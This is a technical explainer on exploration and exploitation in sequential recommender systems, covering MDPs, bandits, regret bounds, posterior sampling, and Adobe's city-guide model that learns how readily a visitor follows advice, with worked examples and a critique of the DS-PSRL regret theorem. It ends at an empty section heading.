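# Exploration and exploitation in sequential recommendation: user models with unknown parameters, regret guarantees and risks

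## Recommendation as a sequence of decisions about a partly unknown user

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as films, news stories or places to visit, for a particular person. A sequential recommender makes these selections one after another and uses each response in the next selection. It starts with little information about the person, so it has to make some recommendations mainly to learn what they like. Researchers call this *exploration*, and they call recommending whatever now looks best *exploitation*. Each exploratory recommendation may be wasted, but a system that explores too little may keep recommending a mediocre item indefinitely. People also change in response to what they see. For example, a traveller who has just spent three hours in one museum may not want to visit another.

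Many recommenders ignore such changes and only predict how much a person will like each item, then show the items with the highest estimates. *An MDP-based Recommender System* (2013), the online posting of a 2002 paper, makes an early argument that each recommendation is a decision, which a system should make with the rest of the interaction in mind. The paper proposes using a Markov decision process to do this.

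### States, actions and the long run

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice. For example, a travel app might suggest places to one visitor in a city. The *state* summarizes whatever about the visitor matters for what happens next, in this case whether they are "rested" or "tired". The *action* is the app's suggestion, a museum or a park. The *reward* is 1 if the visitor gives the place a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of each next state, given the current state and the action. Real systems need richer states. The survey *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021) defines the state as the user's preferences and past history with the system, and bases the reward on the user's feedback.

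Suppose the visitor goes wherever the app suggests. A rested visitor likes the museum 80% of the time and the park 60% of the time, while a tired visitor likes the museum 30% of the time and the park 20%. A park visit always leaves the visitor rested. A museum visit leaves a rested visitor tired with probability θ, and a tired visitor stays tired.

A *policy* is a rule that says which item to recommend in each state. A *myopic* policy picks the item with the best immediate expected response, which here is always the museum. The visitor eventually tires, stays tired, and from then on likes only 30% of the suggestions. If the policy always suggests the park, the visitor likes 60% of them. A more careful policy suggests the museum to a rested visitor and the park to a tired one. Under that policy the visitor is rested in a share 1/(1 + θ) of the steps, so the average reward is (0.8 + 0.2θ)/(1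 + θ). This is 0.68 when θ = ¼, which is better than always suggesting the park, and 0.54 when θ = ¾, which is worse. The two policies do equally well at θ = ½.

All these figures are *long-run average rewards*, meaning the total reward divided by the number of steps, in the limit as that number grows. The policies in the example look only at the current state and ignore how the visitor got there. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that some policy of this kind is always optimal when the state is fully visible.

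### The unknown number

Without knowing θ, the app cannot work out which policy is best. Gopalan and Mannor (2015), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, study a general form of this problem, in which a learner faces one MDP from a family, with one MDP for each possible θ, and is not told which. A *parametrised MDP* is one whose rewards or transition probabilities are determined by a few unknown numbers, called parameters. A parameter that describes a person is a *user parameter*. It may govern the transitions, like the tiring rate above, or the rewards, like the share of museum visits that this visitor enjoys. It could also describe how readily the visitor follows advice.

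An app that only exploits its current estimate of θ may never correct it. If it starts from the estimate θ = ¾, it will suggest the park every time, and park visits give no information about how tiring museums are. If the true value is ¼, the app will keep earning 0.60 per step when it could earn 0.68.

### Bandits, and what a test costs

The reward lost while learning is easiest to see in a simpler problem, the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm picks one of several actions, or arms, in each round. It receives a reward from a distribution that depends only on the arm, and it doesn't observe the rewards the other arms would have given. In one of the book's examples, a news website picks an article header for each new visitor and records whether the visitor clicks.

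A bandit model includes exploration but no state transitions. Applied to the travel app, it would give the fifth museum in a row the same chance of a thumbs-up as the first. In an MDP, today's recommendation changes the user's state tomorrow. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, an overview of work at Adobe, that bandit recommenders treat every visit as a new person from the same population. Their natural metric is therefore clicks per visit, while a system that plans over a person's whole series of visits aims at clicks per visitor. A patient strategy may get fewer clicks per visit but more per visitor if it brings people back often enough.

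A bandit model is enough to show the arithmetic of exploration, though. Suppose the app will make 100 recommendations from two genres of outing. The visitor is known to click on the first genre half the time. The second genre is new, and its click rate is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. Its expected click rate is therefore also 50%, so a myopic policy gains nothing by trying it.

If the new genre's rate is 30%, never trying it loses no clicks. If its rate is 70%, never trying it loses 0.2 expected clicks per recommendation, or 20 over the whole run. The average loss is 10 clicks.

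Now suppose the app shows the new genre ten times and keeps it if the visitor clicks at least five times. If the true rate is 70%, the trials lose nothing, because the new genre is the better one. But there is a 4.7% chance of four clicks or fewer, in which case the app drops the genre and loses 0.2 clicks on each of the remaining 90 recommendations, or 18 in all. The expected loss is therefore 0.85 clicks. If the true rate is 30%, the trials lose 2 clicks, and there is a 15.0% chance of five clicks or more, in which case the app keeps the worse genre and loses another 18. The expected loss is then 2 + 2.70 = 4.70 clicks. The average over the two cases is 2.78 clicks.

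| Rule over 100 recommendations | Loss if the new genre's rate is 30% | Loss if it is 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the known genre | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Always the new genre | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten trials, keep after five or more clicks | 4.70 | 0.85 | 2.78 |

### Regret

The losses in the table are *regret*, the total reward lost over a given number of steps compared with the best policy for the true parameters. For MDPs, *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) similarly defines the regret after T steps as Tρ\* minus the total reward the learner collected, where ρ\* is the best attainable long-run average reward.

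Some regret is unavoidable because a system cannot learn without sometimes choosing badly, so theorists study how fast regret grows. If it grows in proportion to time, the system keeps losing the same amount per step. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per step approaches zero. For example, if regret after T steps is √T clicks, it is 10 clicks after 100 steps, or 0.1 per step, and 1,000 clicks after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. Total regret keeps rising, but the system's average performance approaches that of the best policy. This can take a long time. Under the bounds of Jaksch and colleagues, guaranteeing half the average loss takes roughly four times as many steps.

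The ten-trial rule fails this test because its decision is final and, averaged over the two cases, wrong about one time in ten. When the run grows from 100 recommendations to 10,000, the average regret rises from 2.78 to about 198. That is close to 0.02 clicks per recommendation, and the rate stays there however long the run lasts. For the average loss per recommendation to approach zero, a rule has to let later responses overturn earlier decisions or lengthen the trial as the run gets longer.

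Regret guarantees summarize a column of losses in one of two ways. *Bayesian regret* is the average loss over the parameter values, weighted by the system's prior, the probabilities it assigns to those values before seeing any responses. For the ten-trial rule in the table, this average is 2.78. A *worst-case regret* bound has to hold for every parameter value in the model. For the ten-trial rule, the larger loss is 4.70.

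The choice matters most when the prior is wrong. Suppose that nine visitors in ten actually have the 30% rate. Averaged over all visitors, the ten-trial rule then loses about 4.3 clicks, while never trying the new genre loses only 2. This reverses the ranking of the two rules, but their worst-case figures are still 4.70 and 20. A small average can also hide a bad outcome for a rare kind of user. For example, an average regret of 10 clicks is compatible with a regret of 1,000 for one user in a hundred. Gopalan and Mannor call Bayesian regret arguably the weaker notion for this reason. Worst-case results also don't require the algorithm to know the prior, as *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) notes.

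An algorithm that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule can be judged by either kind of regret, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses. The two kinds are also partly connected. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved a Bayesian bound and then showed that the average loss also vanishes for any group of models to which the prior gives nonzero probability. The bound loosens as that probability shrinks, so it is a hundred times looser for a group with a prior probability of 1%.

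### Two ways to explore

Both main methods of exploration use the data to determine when to stop testing. The first relies on the *posterior*, the system's probabilities for the parameter values after it has seen the user's responses. Bayes' rule multiplies each value's prior probability by the chance of the observed response under that value, then rescales the results so they add up to one. In the genre example, one click raises the probability of the 70% rate from 0.5 to 0.7. A click and a miss cancel out, so five clicks in ten trials leave that probability at 0.5.

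*Posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling or PSRL, draws one parameter value at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, updates the posterior and draws again. The app would show the new genre with probability 0.7 after one click and about 0.03 after four straight misses. In an MDP the draw is a complete model, and Osband and colleagues have the system follow the best policy for that model throughout a fixed-length episode.

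Thompson sampling is appealing because it concentrates its tests where they might change the decision. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. The first has earned 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the second 400 in 1,000, and the third 2 in 5. A greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, would almost never try the third again. A rule that explores at random would test the second and third equally often, although the second has practically no chance of being best. Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best, here about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The tutorial also reports ten thousand simulations of a harder case, with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The greedy rule sometimes settled on an inferior action after a lucky start, and its loss per period never approached zero,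 as Thompson sampling's did.

*Optimism* means acting on the most favourable model that the data still allow. Either that model is right and the system is already making the best choices, or it is wrong and the disappointing responses are evidence against it. The UCRL2 algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues keeps a set of MDPs that are statistically plausible given the observations, finds the one with the highest attainable average reward, and follows a near-optimal policy for it until it has enough new data to recalculate. In the genre example, an optimistic app could treat the new genre's rate as 70% until misses outnumber clicks by four, when the posterior probability of that rate has fallen to about 3%. This rule's average regret is about 1.3 clicks, less than half that of the ten-trial rule. It drops an unpopular genre after ten showings on average and seldom abandons a popular one.

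Exploration causes more regret in an MDP than in a bandit, whichever method a designer picks, because a bad recommendation can leave the user in a poor state instead of wasting only one round. Jaksch and colleagues show that regret in an MDP must therefore depend on the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to another.

### Why a few parameters help

Suppose the travel app covers 20 places and its state is the last place visited. Without further assumptions, each of the 400 combinations of state and suggestion has its own list of probabilities for the next state, with 19 free numbers in each list, or 7,600 in total. A response to one suggestion in one state gives information about only one list, and no visitor stays long enough for the app to learn every list separately. If all the lists depend on a single θ, every response is evidence about every state.

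Gopalan and Mannor illustrate the gain with a queue whose manager can serve customers fast or slowly and does not know how often new ones arrive. If the arrival rate is constant, every change in queue length gives information about it, and a few observations are enough to estimate it closely. They simulated a harder version with 51 possible queue lengths and an arrival rate that varied with length according to two unknown parameters. Over runs of up to a million steps, Thompson sampling had much lower regret than UCRL2, which learns about each state separately.

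*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that unmodified posterior sampling achieves the best Bayesian regret rate that any method can guarantee across all priors, up to logarithmic factors. When the system must learn a full table of S states and A actions, that rate grows with √(SA). When the transition probabilities are a mixture of known components with d unknown weights, the rate grows with d and does not depend on the number of states.

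The saving depends on the family of models being right. If a visitor tires quickly in galleries and slowly in churches, an app with a single tiring rate will estimate a rate somewhere between the two, and more data will only narrow the estimate around that wrong value. Gopalan and Mannor prove their guarantee for a prior that puts enough probability close to the true parameter, which presupposes that the family contains it.

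## A city guide that learns how readily a visitor follows advice

Researchers at Adobe developed a model for a guide that suggests sights to a tourist one after another. Each visitor has one unknown number, θ, the *propensity to listen*, which sets how much a suggestion raises the chance that the visitor goes to the suggested place. *An Interactive Points of Interest Guidance System* (Theocharous, Vlassis and Wen, 2017) proposed the model, and *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Theocharous, Wen and colleagues, 2017) then supplied a theory for its learning algorithm.

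### From recorded trips to a model of advice

A new guide has no record of how anyone responds to its suggestions, but records of where people went without it are much easier to find. The Adobe researchers call these *passive data* because they contain no recommendations. Guidebooks and friends may well have advised the travellers, so "passive" means only that the guide gave them no advice.

From these records the designers estimate P(s | X), the chance that someone who has visited the places X, in that order, goes to place s next. A city with 88 sights has 681,472 possible sequences of three, so a few thousand recorded trips cover far too few of them to estimate each one separately. As Theocharous and colleagues explain in their 2020 overview, the designers therefore used a *probabilistic suffix tree*, which stores next-place probabilities only for the most frequent recent histories. Suppose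 the tree has one entry for "market" and another for "cathedral, then market". The longer entry applies to visitors who came to the market from the cathedral, and the shorter one to everyone else at the market. Each entry is a state of the MDP.

The tree describes what people do without advice. To add the effect of advice, let p be the chance that the visitor would have gone to the recommended place anyway. The model changes the probabilities as follows:

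- The chance of the recommended place becomes p^(1/θ).
- The chance of every other place s becomes P(s | X) / z(θ), where z(θ) = (1 − p) / (1 − p^(1/θ)).

The normalising factor z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the total probability of the other places without the recommendation, divided by their total probability with the recommendation.

Suppose half of the people leaving a cathedral go to the market, 40% to the river and 10% to the botanical garden. The guide recommends the garden.

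| Next place | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden (recommended) | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Market | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| River | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

A visitor with θ = 1 ignores the guide, and as θ grows the chance of following it approaches one. The market and the river keep their ratio of five to four at every value of θ. A value below 1 would describe someone who becomes less likely to go somewhere once the guide suggests it, but the theory covers only values of 1 or more.

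Shani, Brafman and Heckerman started from passive data before the Adobe team did. In the 2005 journal version of *An MDP-based Recommender System*, they built an MDP for an online bookshop from purchases made without recommendations. They assumed that recommending a book multiplies its chance of being bought by a factor above 1. A factor of 2 would turn a chance of 0.6 into 1.2, which is impossible, so they used factors only slightly above 1 for popular books and larger ones for rare books. Raising the chance p to the power 1/θ avoids the problem, because the result never exceeds 1. With θ = 2, a chance of 0.6 becomes 0.77.

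The bookshop also tested its system in a live trial, randomly giving about half of its customers recommendations from the MDP and the other half recommendations from a model that only predicted the next purchase. Average profit per session was 28% higher in the MDP group, although a difference that large would have appeared by chance 8% of the time. By then the system had been updating itself on customers' responses for almost a year, so the trial provides little evidence of how well passive data work alone.

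The power formula was also chosen for convenience. Theocharous and colleagues note that many other functions could raise the probabilities. Theirs gives the largest relative boost to the least likely places. At θ = 2, advice roughly triples a 10% chance, multiplies a 1% chance by ten, and multiplies a 0.01% chance by a hundred. But a place that nobody in the data visited after a given history keeps a probability of zero, however strongly the guide recommends it.

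A rival one-parameter model makes quite different predictions. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) uses an adherence level between 0 and 1 to mix the recommended policy with the person's usual one. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns this level from how often the person follows the advice. Under the mixture, someone with a level of 0.24 follows any suggestion at least 24% of the time. For a place with p = 0.1, this person goes there 32% of the time, like an Adobe visitor with θ = 2. For a place with p = 0.001, the mixture gives 24% and the power formula gives 3%. Only data on real responses to unusual suggestions could show which is closer to the truth, and passive data don't include such responses.

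### Updating the posterior by hand

The guide learns θ from whether the visitor follows its suggestions. Suppose θ is 1, 2 or 4, each equally likely at first, and the guide recommends a place with p = 0.1. The visitor accepts with probability 0.10, 0.32 or 0.56, respectively.

Suppose the visitor goes there. Because the prior probabilities are equal, the posterior probabilities are the three chances divided by their sum, which is about 0.98. They are therefore almost equal to the chances themselves, at 0.10, 0.32 and 0.57.

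The guide then recommends another place with p = 0.1, and this time the visitor goes elsewhere. The chances of refusal are 0.90, 0.68 and 0.44. Multiplying the latest probabilities by these chances gives roughly 0.09, 0.22 and 0.25, and dividing each product by their sum gives 0.16, 0.39 and 0.45.

| Probability of each value | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any response | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
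| After an acceptance | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| After a refusal as well | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The acceptance multiplies the odds of θ = 4 over θ = 1 by about 5.6, while the refusal only halves them. The refusal is weak evidence that the visitor ignores advice, because most people would not have gone to the second place anyway.

The place a visitor chooses after refusing a recommendation doesn't help the guide estimate θ. The formula reduces the probabilities of all the other places by the same factor, so θ doesn't affect how likely a visitor who refuses is to choose the market over the river. The guide could use that choice to learn what the visitor likes, but the model has no parameter for this.

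Learning θ can also take longer than a visitor's holiday. If θ is 4 and every suggestion has p = 0.1, the guide needs about 23 suggestions on average before the odds against θ = 2 reach 20 to 1. If the visitor ignores all advice, the guide needs only about six to reach the same odds against θ = 4. The guide learns very little from suggesting places where almost everyone or almost nobody goes, because visitors with different values of θ then behave almost identically.

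### Sampling a value and keeping it

The guide uses a version of posterior sampling called DS-PSRL, short for "deterministic schedule posterior sampling for reinforcement learning". It works as follows:

1. Draw one value of θ at random from the current posterior.
2. Find the best policy for a visitor with exactly that value.
3. Recommend what the policy prescribes, observe where the visitor goes, and update the posterior.
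4. Repeat step 3 with the same policy until the number of recommendations reaches the next power of two, then return to step 1.

New draws therefore happen at recommendations 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the example above, the guide might draw θ = 4 at the start, and the visitor accepts its first suggestion. At the second recommendation the guide draws again and gets θ = 4 with probability 0.57. The visitor's refusal of that recommendation changes the posterior immediately, but the third recommendation still uses the policy from the second draw. The refusal can affect the guide's policy only at the fourth recommendation, when it draws again.

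This schedule needs very little computation because DS-PSRL performs the most demanding step, finding the best policy, only 14 times in 10,000 recommendations. If the guide has only a handful of possible values of θ, the designers can solve every MDP in advance and store the policies in tables, so the guide only has to switch tables when it changes policy. But an unlucky draw lasts a long time. A value drawn at recommendation 64 is used until recommendation 127, even if the visitor's responses contradicted it long ago. Such draws become rarer as the posterior narrows, and Theocharous and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm's Bayesian regret grows roughly with √T.

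### Tests on a river and a control problem

*Scalar Posterior Sampling with Applications* (Theocharous, Wen and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the theory, compared DS-PSRL with Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes (TSDE). TSDE draws new models much more often. It draws one whenever the current policy has lasted one step longer than the previous one, or when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. It therefore has to keep a count for every combination of state and action.

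Most of the tests used RiverSwim, a standard problem in which a simulated swimmer moves along a chain of positions. Swimming left, with the current, always works, but swimming right sometimes fails. The swimmer starts at the left end, where swimming left earns a reward of 5, while swimming right at the far end earns 10,000. An agent has to give up small, certain rewards for a long time before it can discover whether it can reach the large one.

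In the first experiment, the river had 50 positions and one unknown number, which made the chance of failure either high everywhere or low everywhere. The true chance was low, so the best policy was always to swim right. Both algorithms learned this quickly, but over 10,000 steps DS-PSRL changed policy 14 times and TSDE 159 times.

In the second experiment, the chance of failure near the starting point was equally high under both possibilities, and it fell further upstream only under the true value. The best policy at the start was nevertheless to swim left under one possibility and right under the other. An agent that keeps drawing new values in this stretch keeps changing direction and learns nothing there about which value is correct. If the odds are even and it draws at every step, it tries to swim right only half the time, and some of those attempts fail, so on balance it drifts left.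 DS-PSRL keeps to each direction long enough to reach the part of the river where the two possibilities differ. TSDE, which changed policy 315 times, did much worse than DS-PSRL, as did an algorithm that drew a new value at every step.

The team also tried two cases that their regret theorem does not cover. In shorter rivers, the agent had to learn 43 or 58 transition probabilities, and DS-PSRL's advantage over TSDE grew with the number of unknowns. The last test was a linear control problem, in which a controller tries to keep a penalty low in a system described by two numbers, without knowing the two matrices that govern the system's motion. All the algorithms learned quickly, including the one that drew a new model at every step, so keeping the same policy for longer gave no advantage.

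| Test | Unknown | Steps | Policy changes, DS-PSRL | Policy changes, TSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River, 50 positions, uniform failure rate | 1 number | 10,000 | 14 | 159 |
| River, 50 positions, identical lower stretch | 1 number | 10,000 | 14 | 315 |
| River, 15 positions | 43 numbers | 10,000 | 14 | 274 |
| River, 20 positions | 58 numbers | 10,000 | 14 | 301 |
| Linear control | two 2 × 2 matrices | 1,000 | 10 | 60 |

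None of these experiments involved recommendations or people. They show that DS-PSRL can learn with few policy changes, and that frequent changes can be harmful when the informative states are far away. The second point probably matters less for a city guide, because almost every response to a suggestion gives some information about θ.

### A simulated guide to Melbourne

The 2020 overview reports a test of the guide itself, with simulated visitors. The team used the locations of photographs on Flickr to reconstruct 7,246 trips among 88 places in and around Melbourne, and fitted a suffix tree to them. The simulated visitors had a θ of 1, 10 or 20. The guide could suggest any of the 88 places or stay silent. Its reward was higher for places that were popular in the data, and fell by 0.2 for each suggestion and by a further 0.4 if the visitor had recently seen the suggested place.

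Theocharous and colleagues compared a guide that plans ahead with a greedy one. When θ was known, the planning guide's average reward per step was 0.50 and the greedy guide's was 0.45. When both guides had to learn θ by posterior sampling, the averages were 0.42 and 0.32, so planning ahead helped more in that case.

The planning guide also made fewer suggestions. In an example where each suggestion carried a penalty of 0.3, the greedy guide alternated between places 72 and 71 for its first six recommendations. The planning guide suggested place 72, then place 51, then nothing, and repeated that sequence, so it still suggested each place twice in six steps.

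The simulated visitors followed the power formula exactly, so the test could not show whether real tourists do. Two of the three types were also very compliant. If 1% of visitors would choose a place without advice, the formula gives a 63% chance that a visitor chooses it when it is recommended at θ = 10, and a 79% chance at θ = 20. Probably few tourists follow an app's advice that readily.

The option of staying silent can interrupt learning. If the guide draws θ = 1, it assumes that suggestions have no effect, and since each one carries a penalty, its best policy is to say nothing. Like the travel app that only ever suggests the park, it then learns nothing more about θ until its next draw. One unlucky draw could leave a compliant visitor without advice for a long time, though a guide that has already seen several suggestions accepted would seldom draw θ = 1.

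### What one number leaves out

The model has no separate parameter for personal taste. Every visitor starts from the same crowd probabilities, and in the Melbourne test every visitor's visits earned the guide the same popularity-based rewards. The guide therefore treats any refusal as a sign that the visitor is less inclined to follow advice. Suppose someone follows advice about gardens like a visitor with θ = 4 but ignores advice about museums. If the guide suggests the two equally often, each with p = 0.1, it sees an acceptance rate of 33%, close to the 32% expected at θ = 2. It settles on a value near 2, which is wrong for both, like the app with a single tiring rate for galleries and churches. It will keep suggesting museums and make too little use of advice about gardens.

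The model also can't represent advice that a visitor follows and then regrets. If someone goes to a recommended gallery and wishes they had gone to the river, the guide still records an acceptance. Its estimate of θ goes up, which may lead it to give more advice. It also receives the full reward, because the reward depends on how popular the gallery was with other people. The most compliant visitors are most at risk, since the designers' choice of reward has the most influence on their day. A visitor with θ = 1 is unaffected by a badly chosen reward, because the guide has no influence over them.

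The Adobe researchers acknowledge that current recommenders ignore much of how people make decisions, such as their dislike of losses and their tendency to tire of choosing. They propose that future systems model these biases and "exploit human deviations from perfect rationality" in a way that benefits both the marketer and the consumer. For example, if an investor prefers familiar stocks, the system could make a diversified portfolio look more familiar by mentioning friends who hold similar ones. That might be good for the investor, but the same technique would work equally well for a portfolio that was good only for the seller. A model of how easily a person can be persuaded therefore needs a separate measure of whether the person was glad afterwards.

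The model also leaves out annoyance, because θ never changes. In the model, a visitor who has ignored forty suggestions is as receptive to the next one as to the first. The penalty of 0.2 per suggestion makes the guide offer fewer of them, but the designers set it, and it is the same for patient and irritable visitors. Shani and colleagues had already noticed a similar gap in the bookshop's model, which did not capture that customers who seldom follow the recommendations may start ignoring all of them.

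A visitor's mood also affects their willingness to listen, and it can change within an afternoon. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, deal with this in health apps that recommend a daily activity. They give each patient a changing level of engagement, x, as well as fixed personal parameters. The chance that the patient follows a recommendation is σ(x + μ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and μ depends on the activity. If only one activity is available, the next day's level is

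x(next) = a·x + b·(1 if the app recommended it) + c·(1 if the patient did it) + noise.

Here a sets how long a mood lasts, b is the effect of being asked, and c is the effect of having complied. A burdensome request has a negative b, and an activity that builds a habit has a positive c. For example, take a = 0.8, b = −0.5, c = 0.8 and μ = 0, and ignore the noise. A patient at x = 0 follows a recommendation half the time. If they follow it, the chance that they follow the next day's is 57%. If they ignore it, the chance is 38%, and after a second ignored recommendation it is 29%. One day without a request raises it to 33%. Because requests affect the patient in this way, the app may do better by sometimes asking for nothing, even if its designers set no penalty for asking.

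Pulick and colleagues tested an optimistic learning algorithm on simulated patients built from the data of a trial that prompted office workers to sit less. In the worst cases, its regret was two to three times lower than that of the next-best method, although simpler rules were good enough for some types of patient. The more realistic model needs more data, because with one activity there are four personal parameters to learn instead of one. The method also assumes that the app can observe x directly, for instance by asking patients every day how they feel. A city guide would have to ask its visitors too, which would interrupt them more often.

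## What the city guide's regret guarantee proves

Theocharous and colleagues proved that DS-PSRL, the city guide's learning algorithm, has a Bayesian regret of order CH√(C′T) log T after T recommendations to one visitor. The constants C, H and C′ come from the theorem's assumptions, and the guarantee is informative for an actual tourist only if they are small enough.

The theorem uses losses instead of rewards. Suppose a recommendation has a loss of 0 if the visitor likes it and 1 if not. The regret is the total loss minus T times the best long-run average loss.

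### The assumptions

The MDP has to be *weakly communicating*. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) defines this to mean that the states fall into two groups. Some policy leads from any state in the main group to any other. The visitor leaves the remaining states, such as "just landed at the airport", for good under every policy. The assumption rules out a visitor who deletes the app and never reinstalls it.

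In a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average does not depend on the visitor's starting state, but the total can. For example, suppose the travel app has a tiring rate of ¼ and follows its best policy, which recommends museums to rested visitors and parks to tired ones. A visitor who starts out tired gives 0.48 fewer thumbs-ups in total than one who starts out rested, however long they both stay. H is an upper limit on such differences for any two states and any possible θ.

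The transition probabilities also have to change smoothly with θ. For two visitors with values θ and θ′, the absolute differences between their probabilities of going to each place next must add up to at most C|θ − θ′|. In the city guide, C is 2/e, or about 0.74. The chance of the recommended place, p^(1/θ), rises by at most 1/(eθ) per unit of θ, which is at most 1/e when θ is at least 1. The other places together lose the same amount, so the total change is twice as large. For a place with p = 0.1, going from θ = 1 to θ = 2 raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.32, a total change of 0.43. The theory starts at θ = 1 because the slope has no upper limit as θ approaches zero.

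The last assumption is that the posterior concentrates. When the guide draws a value of θ at recommendation number N, the average squared gap between the drawn and true values, multiplied by N, must never exceed C′ log T. The typical gap therefore has to shrink about as fast as 1/√N.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on the fact that, if the prior is right, the drawn θ and the true θ have the same distribution given a visitor's history. For example, if the posterior after some history gives θ = 4 a probability of 0.7, then 70% of visitors with that history have θ = 4, and the guide draws 4 for 70% of them, though it may draw the wrong value for any one visitor. Averaged over visitors, the best attainable loss for the drawn θ therefore equals the best attainable loss for the true θ, so the proof can use one in place of the other.

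While the guide follows the best policy for the drawn value, this equation holds at every state x:

J + h(x) = ℓ(x, a) + E[h(next state)]

Here J is the best average loss for the drawn value, ℓ(x, a) is the immediate loss, and E is the expectation under the drawn value. The function h(x), which lies between 0 and H, is the extra total loss from being in state x. Rearranging gives ℓ(x, a) − J = h(x) − E[h(next state)], so each step's loss in excess of J equals the expected fall in h. If the drawn value were right and the guide never changed policy, these falls would cancel over a long run, except for at most H from the first and last states.

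The terms don't cancel when the policy changes, because a new θ has a new h. Each change adds at most H to the regret, and DS-PSRL makes at most about log₂ T changes. With H = 10 and 10,000 recommendations, the changes add at most about 130. If the guide changed policy after every 100 recommendations, this bound would be 1,000 and would grow in proportion to T. Osband and Van Roy give this as one reason algorithms for problems that never reset use episodes of growing length.

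A wrong draw breaks it too, because the visitor's next place follows the true θ. The resulting error in the expected h is at most H times the difference in transition probabilities, and so at most CH times the gap between the drawn and the true θ. The proof adds up these gaps as follows:

1. An episode that begins at recommendation N lasts N recommendations, and its average squared gap is at most C′ log T/N. Its squared gaps therefore add up to at most C′ log T. The proof allows twice that.
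2. There are about log T episodes, so all the squared gaps add up to at most 2C′(log T)².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T gaps is at most the square root of T times the sum of their squares, which is √(2C′T) log T.

Putting the pieces together gives

regret ≤ H log₂ T + CH√(2C′T) log T + H.

The published theorem leaves H out of its headline rate, as a constant, although H multiplies every term.

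### What the bound amounts to for one visitor

Let H = 10, so that a bad state can waste at most ten recommendations, and let C′ = 1. A guide can lose at most 1 per recommendation, so the regret is trivially at most T.

| Recommendations to one visitor | Trivial bound | Theorem's bound (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 560 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
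| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 144,000 |

The theorem's bound drops below the trivial one after about 9,300 recommendations, which would take two and a half years at ten a day. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm in the main term, and if the base is 2, the number rises to about 23,000. Guaranteeing an average loss within 0.1 of the best takes about 2.3 million recommendations.

The guide's actual regret can be far smaller than the guaranteed bound. Suppose again that θ is 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability and that every suggestion has p = 0.1. The chance of drawing a wrong value is 67% at the first recommendation, 42% at the eighth and 14% at the 32nd. On average, the guide follows a policy for the wrong θ for about 19 recommendations, however long the visitor stays. Even if it lost all possible reward on those recommendations and each wrong policy left the visitor in the worst possible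 state, its average regret would be below 60.

The bound is so much larger mainly because it multiplies each gap by CH, which is about 7.4 here. Any wrong draw is off by at least 1, so in the proof it contributes more than 7 per recommendation, although no recommendation can add more than 1 to the regret. A smaller C′ would not help, since in this example C′ has to be at least 1.3 for T = 10,000. If the Melbourne test's values of 1, 10 and 20 are equally likely, the first draw alone requires a C′ of about 13.

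### How the size of the catalogue comes back

The theorem's formula does not contain the number of places or possible suggestions. Theocharous and colleagues present this as an advantage over algorithms that learn about each state separately. But to show that the guide's posterior concentrates, they also assume in an appendix that, after every history, each place has a probability between Δ and 1 − Δ of being the next one visited without advice.

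With 88 places, Δ can be at most 1/88, because the probabilities add up to one. Real trips break the assumption outright, as most places never follow most histories in the data and the power formula keeps a zero at zero. Suppose, then, that the designers replace the zeros with small probabilities. The appendix's limit on the average squared gap after t recommendations contains the factor

exp(−c²δ²t + B√(2tL)),

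where δ is the distance from the true θ to the nearest other candidate, B limits how much evidence a single response can give, and L is a slowly growing logarithm. For small Δ, the constant c is roughly Δ divided by the square of the largest θ.

The limit is useless until c²δ²t exceeds B√(2tL). For 88 equally popular places and the values 1, 10 and 20, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ recommendations. The waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/c⁴, so doubling the number of places multiplies it by about sixteen.

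The posterior moves much faster than this in practice. If the visitor's θ is 10 and every suggestion has p = 0.1, the guide needs two or three suggestions to reach odds of 20 to 1 against θ = 1, and about 76 to reach the same odds against θ = 20. The appendix has to cover a guide that always makes the least informative suggestion, but a real guide mostly recommends places that some visitors would skip.

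The appendix also assumes that the guide recommends something at every step, but the Melbourne guide makes no recommendation when it draws θ = 1. Suppose its prior gives θ = 1 a probability of 99% and θ = 4 a probability of 1%, and a visitor with θ = 4 arrives. Because the guide draws θ only 14 times in 10,000 steps, there is an 87% chance that this visitor never receives a suggestion. The posterior does not concentrate in that case, so the theorem does not cover it.

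### An error in an earlier proof

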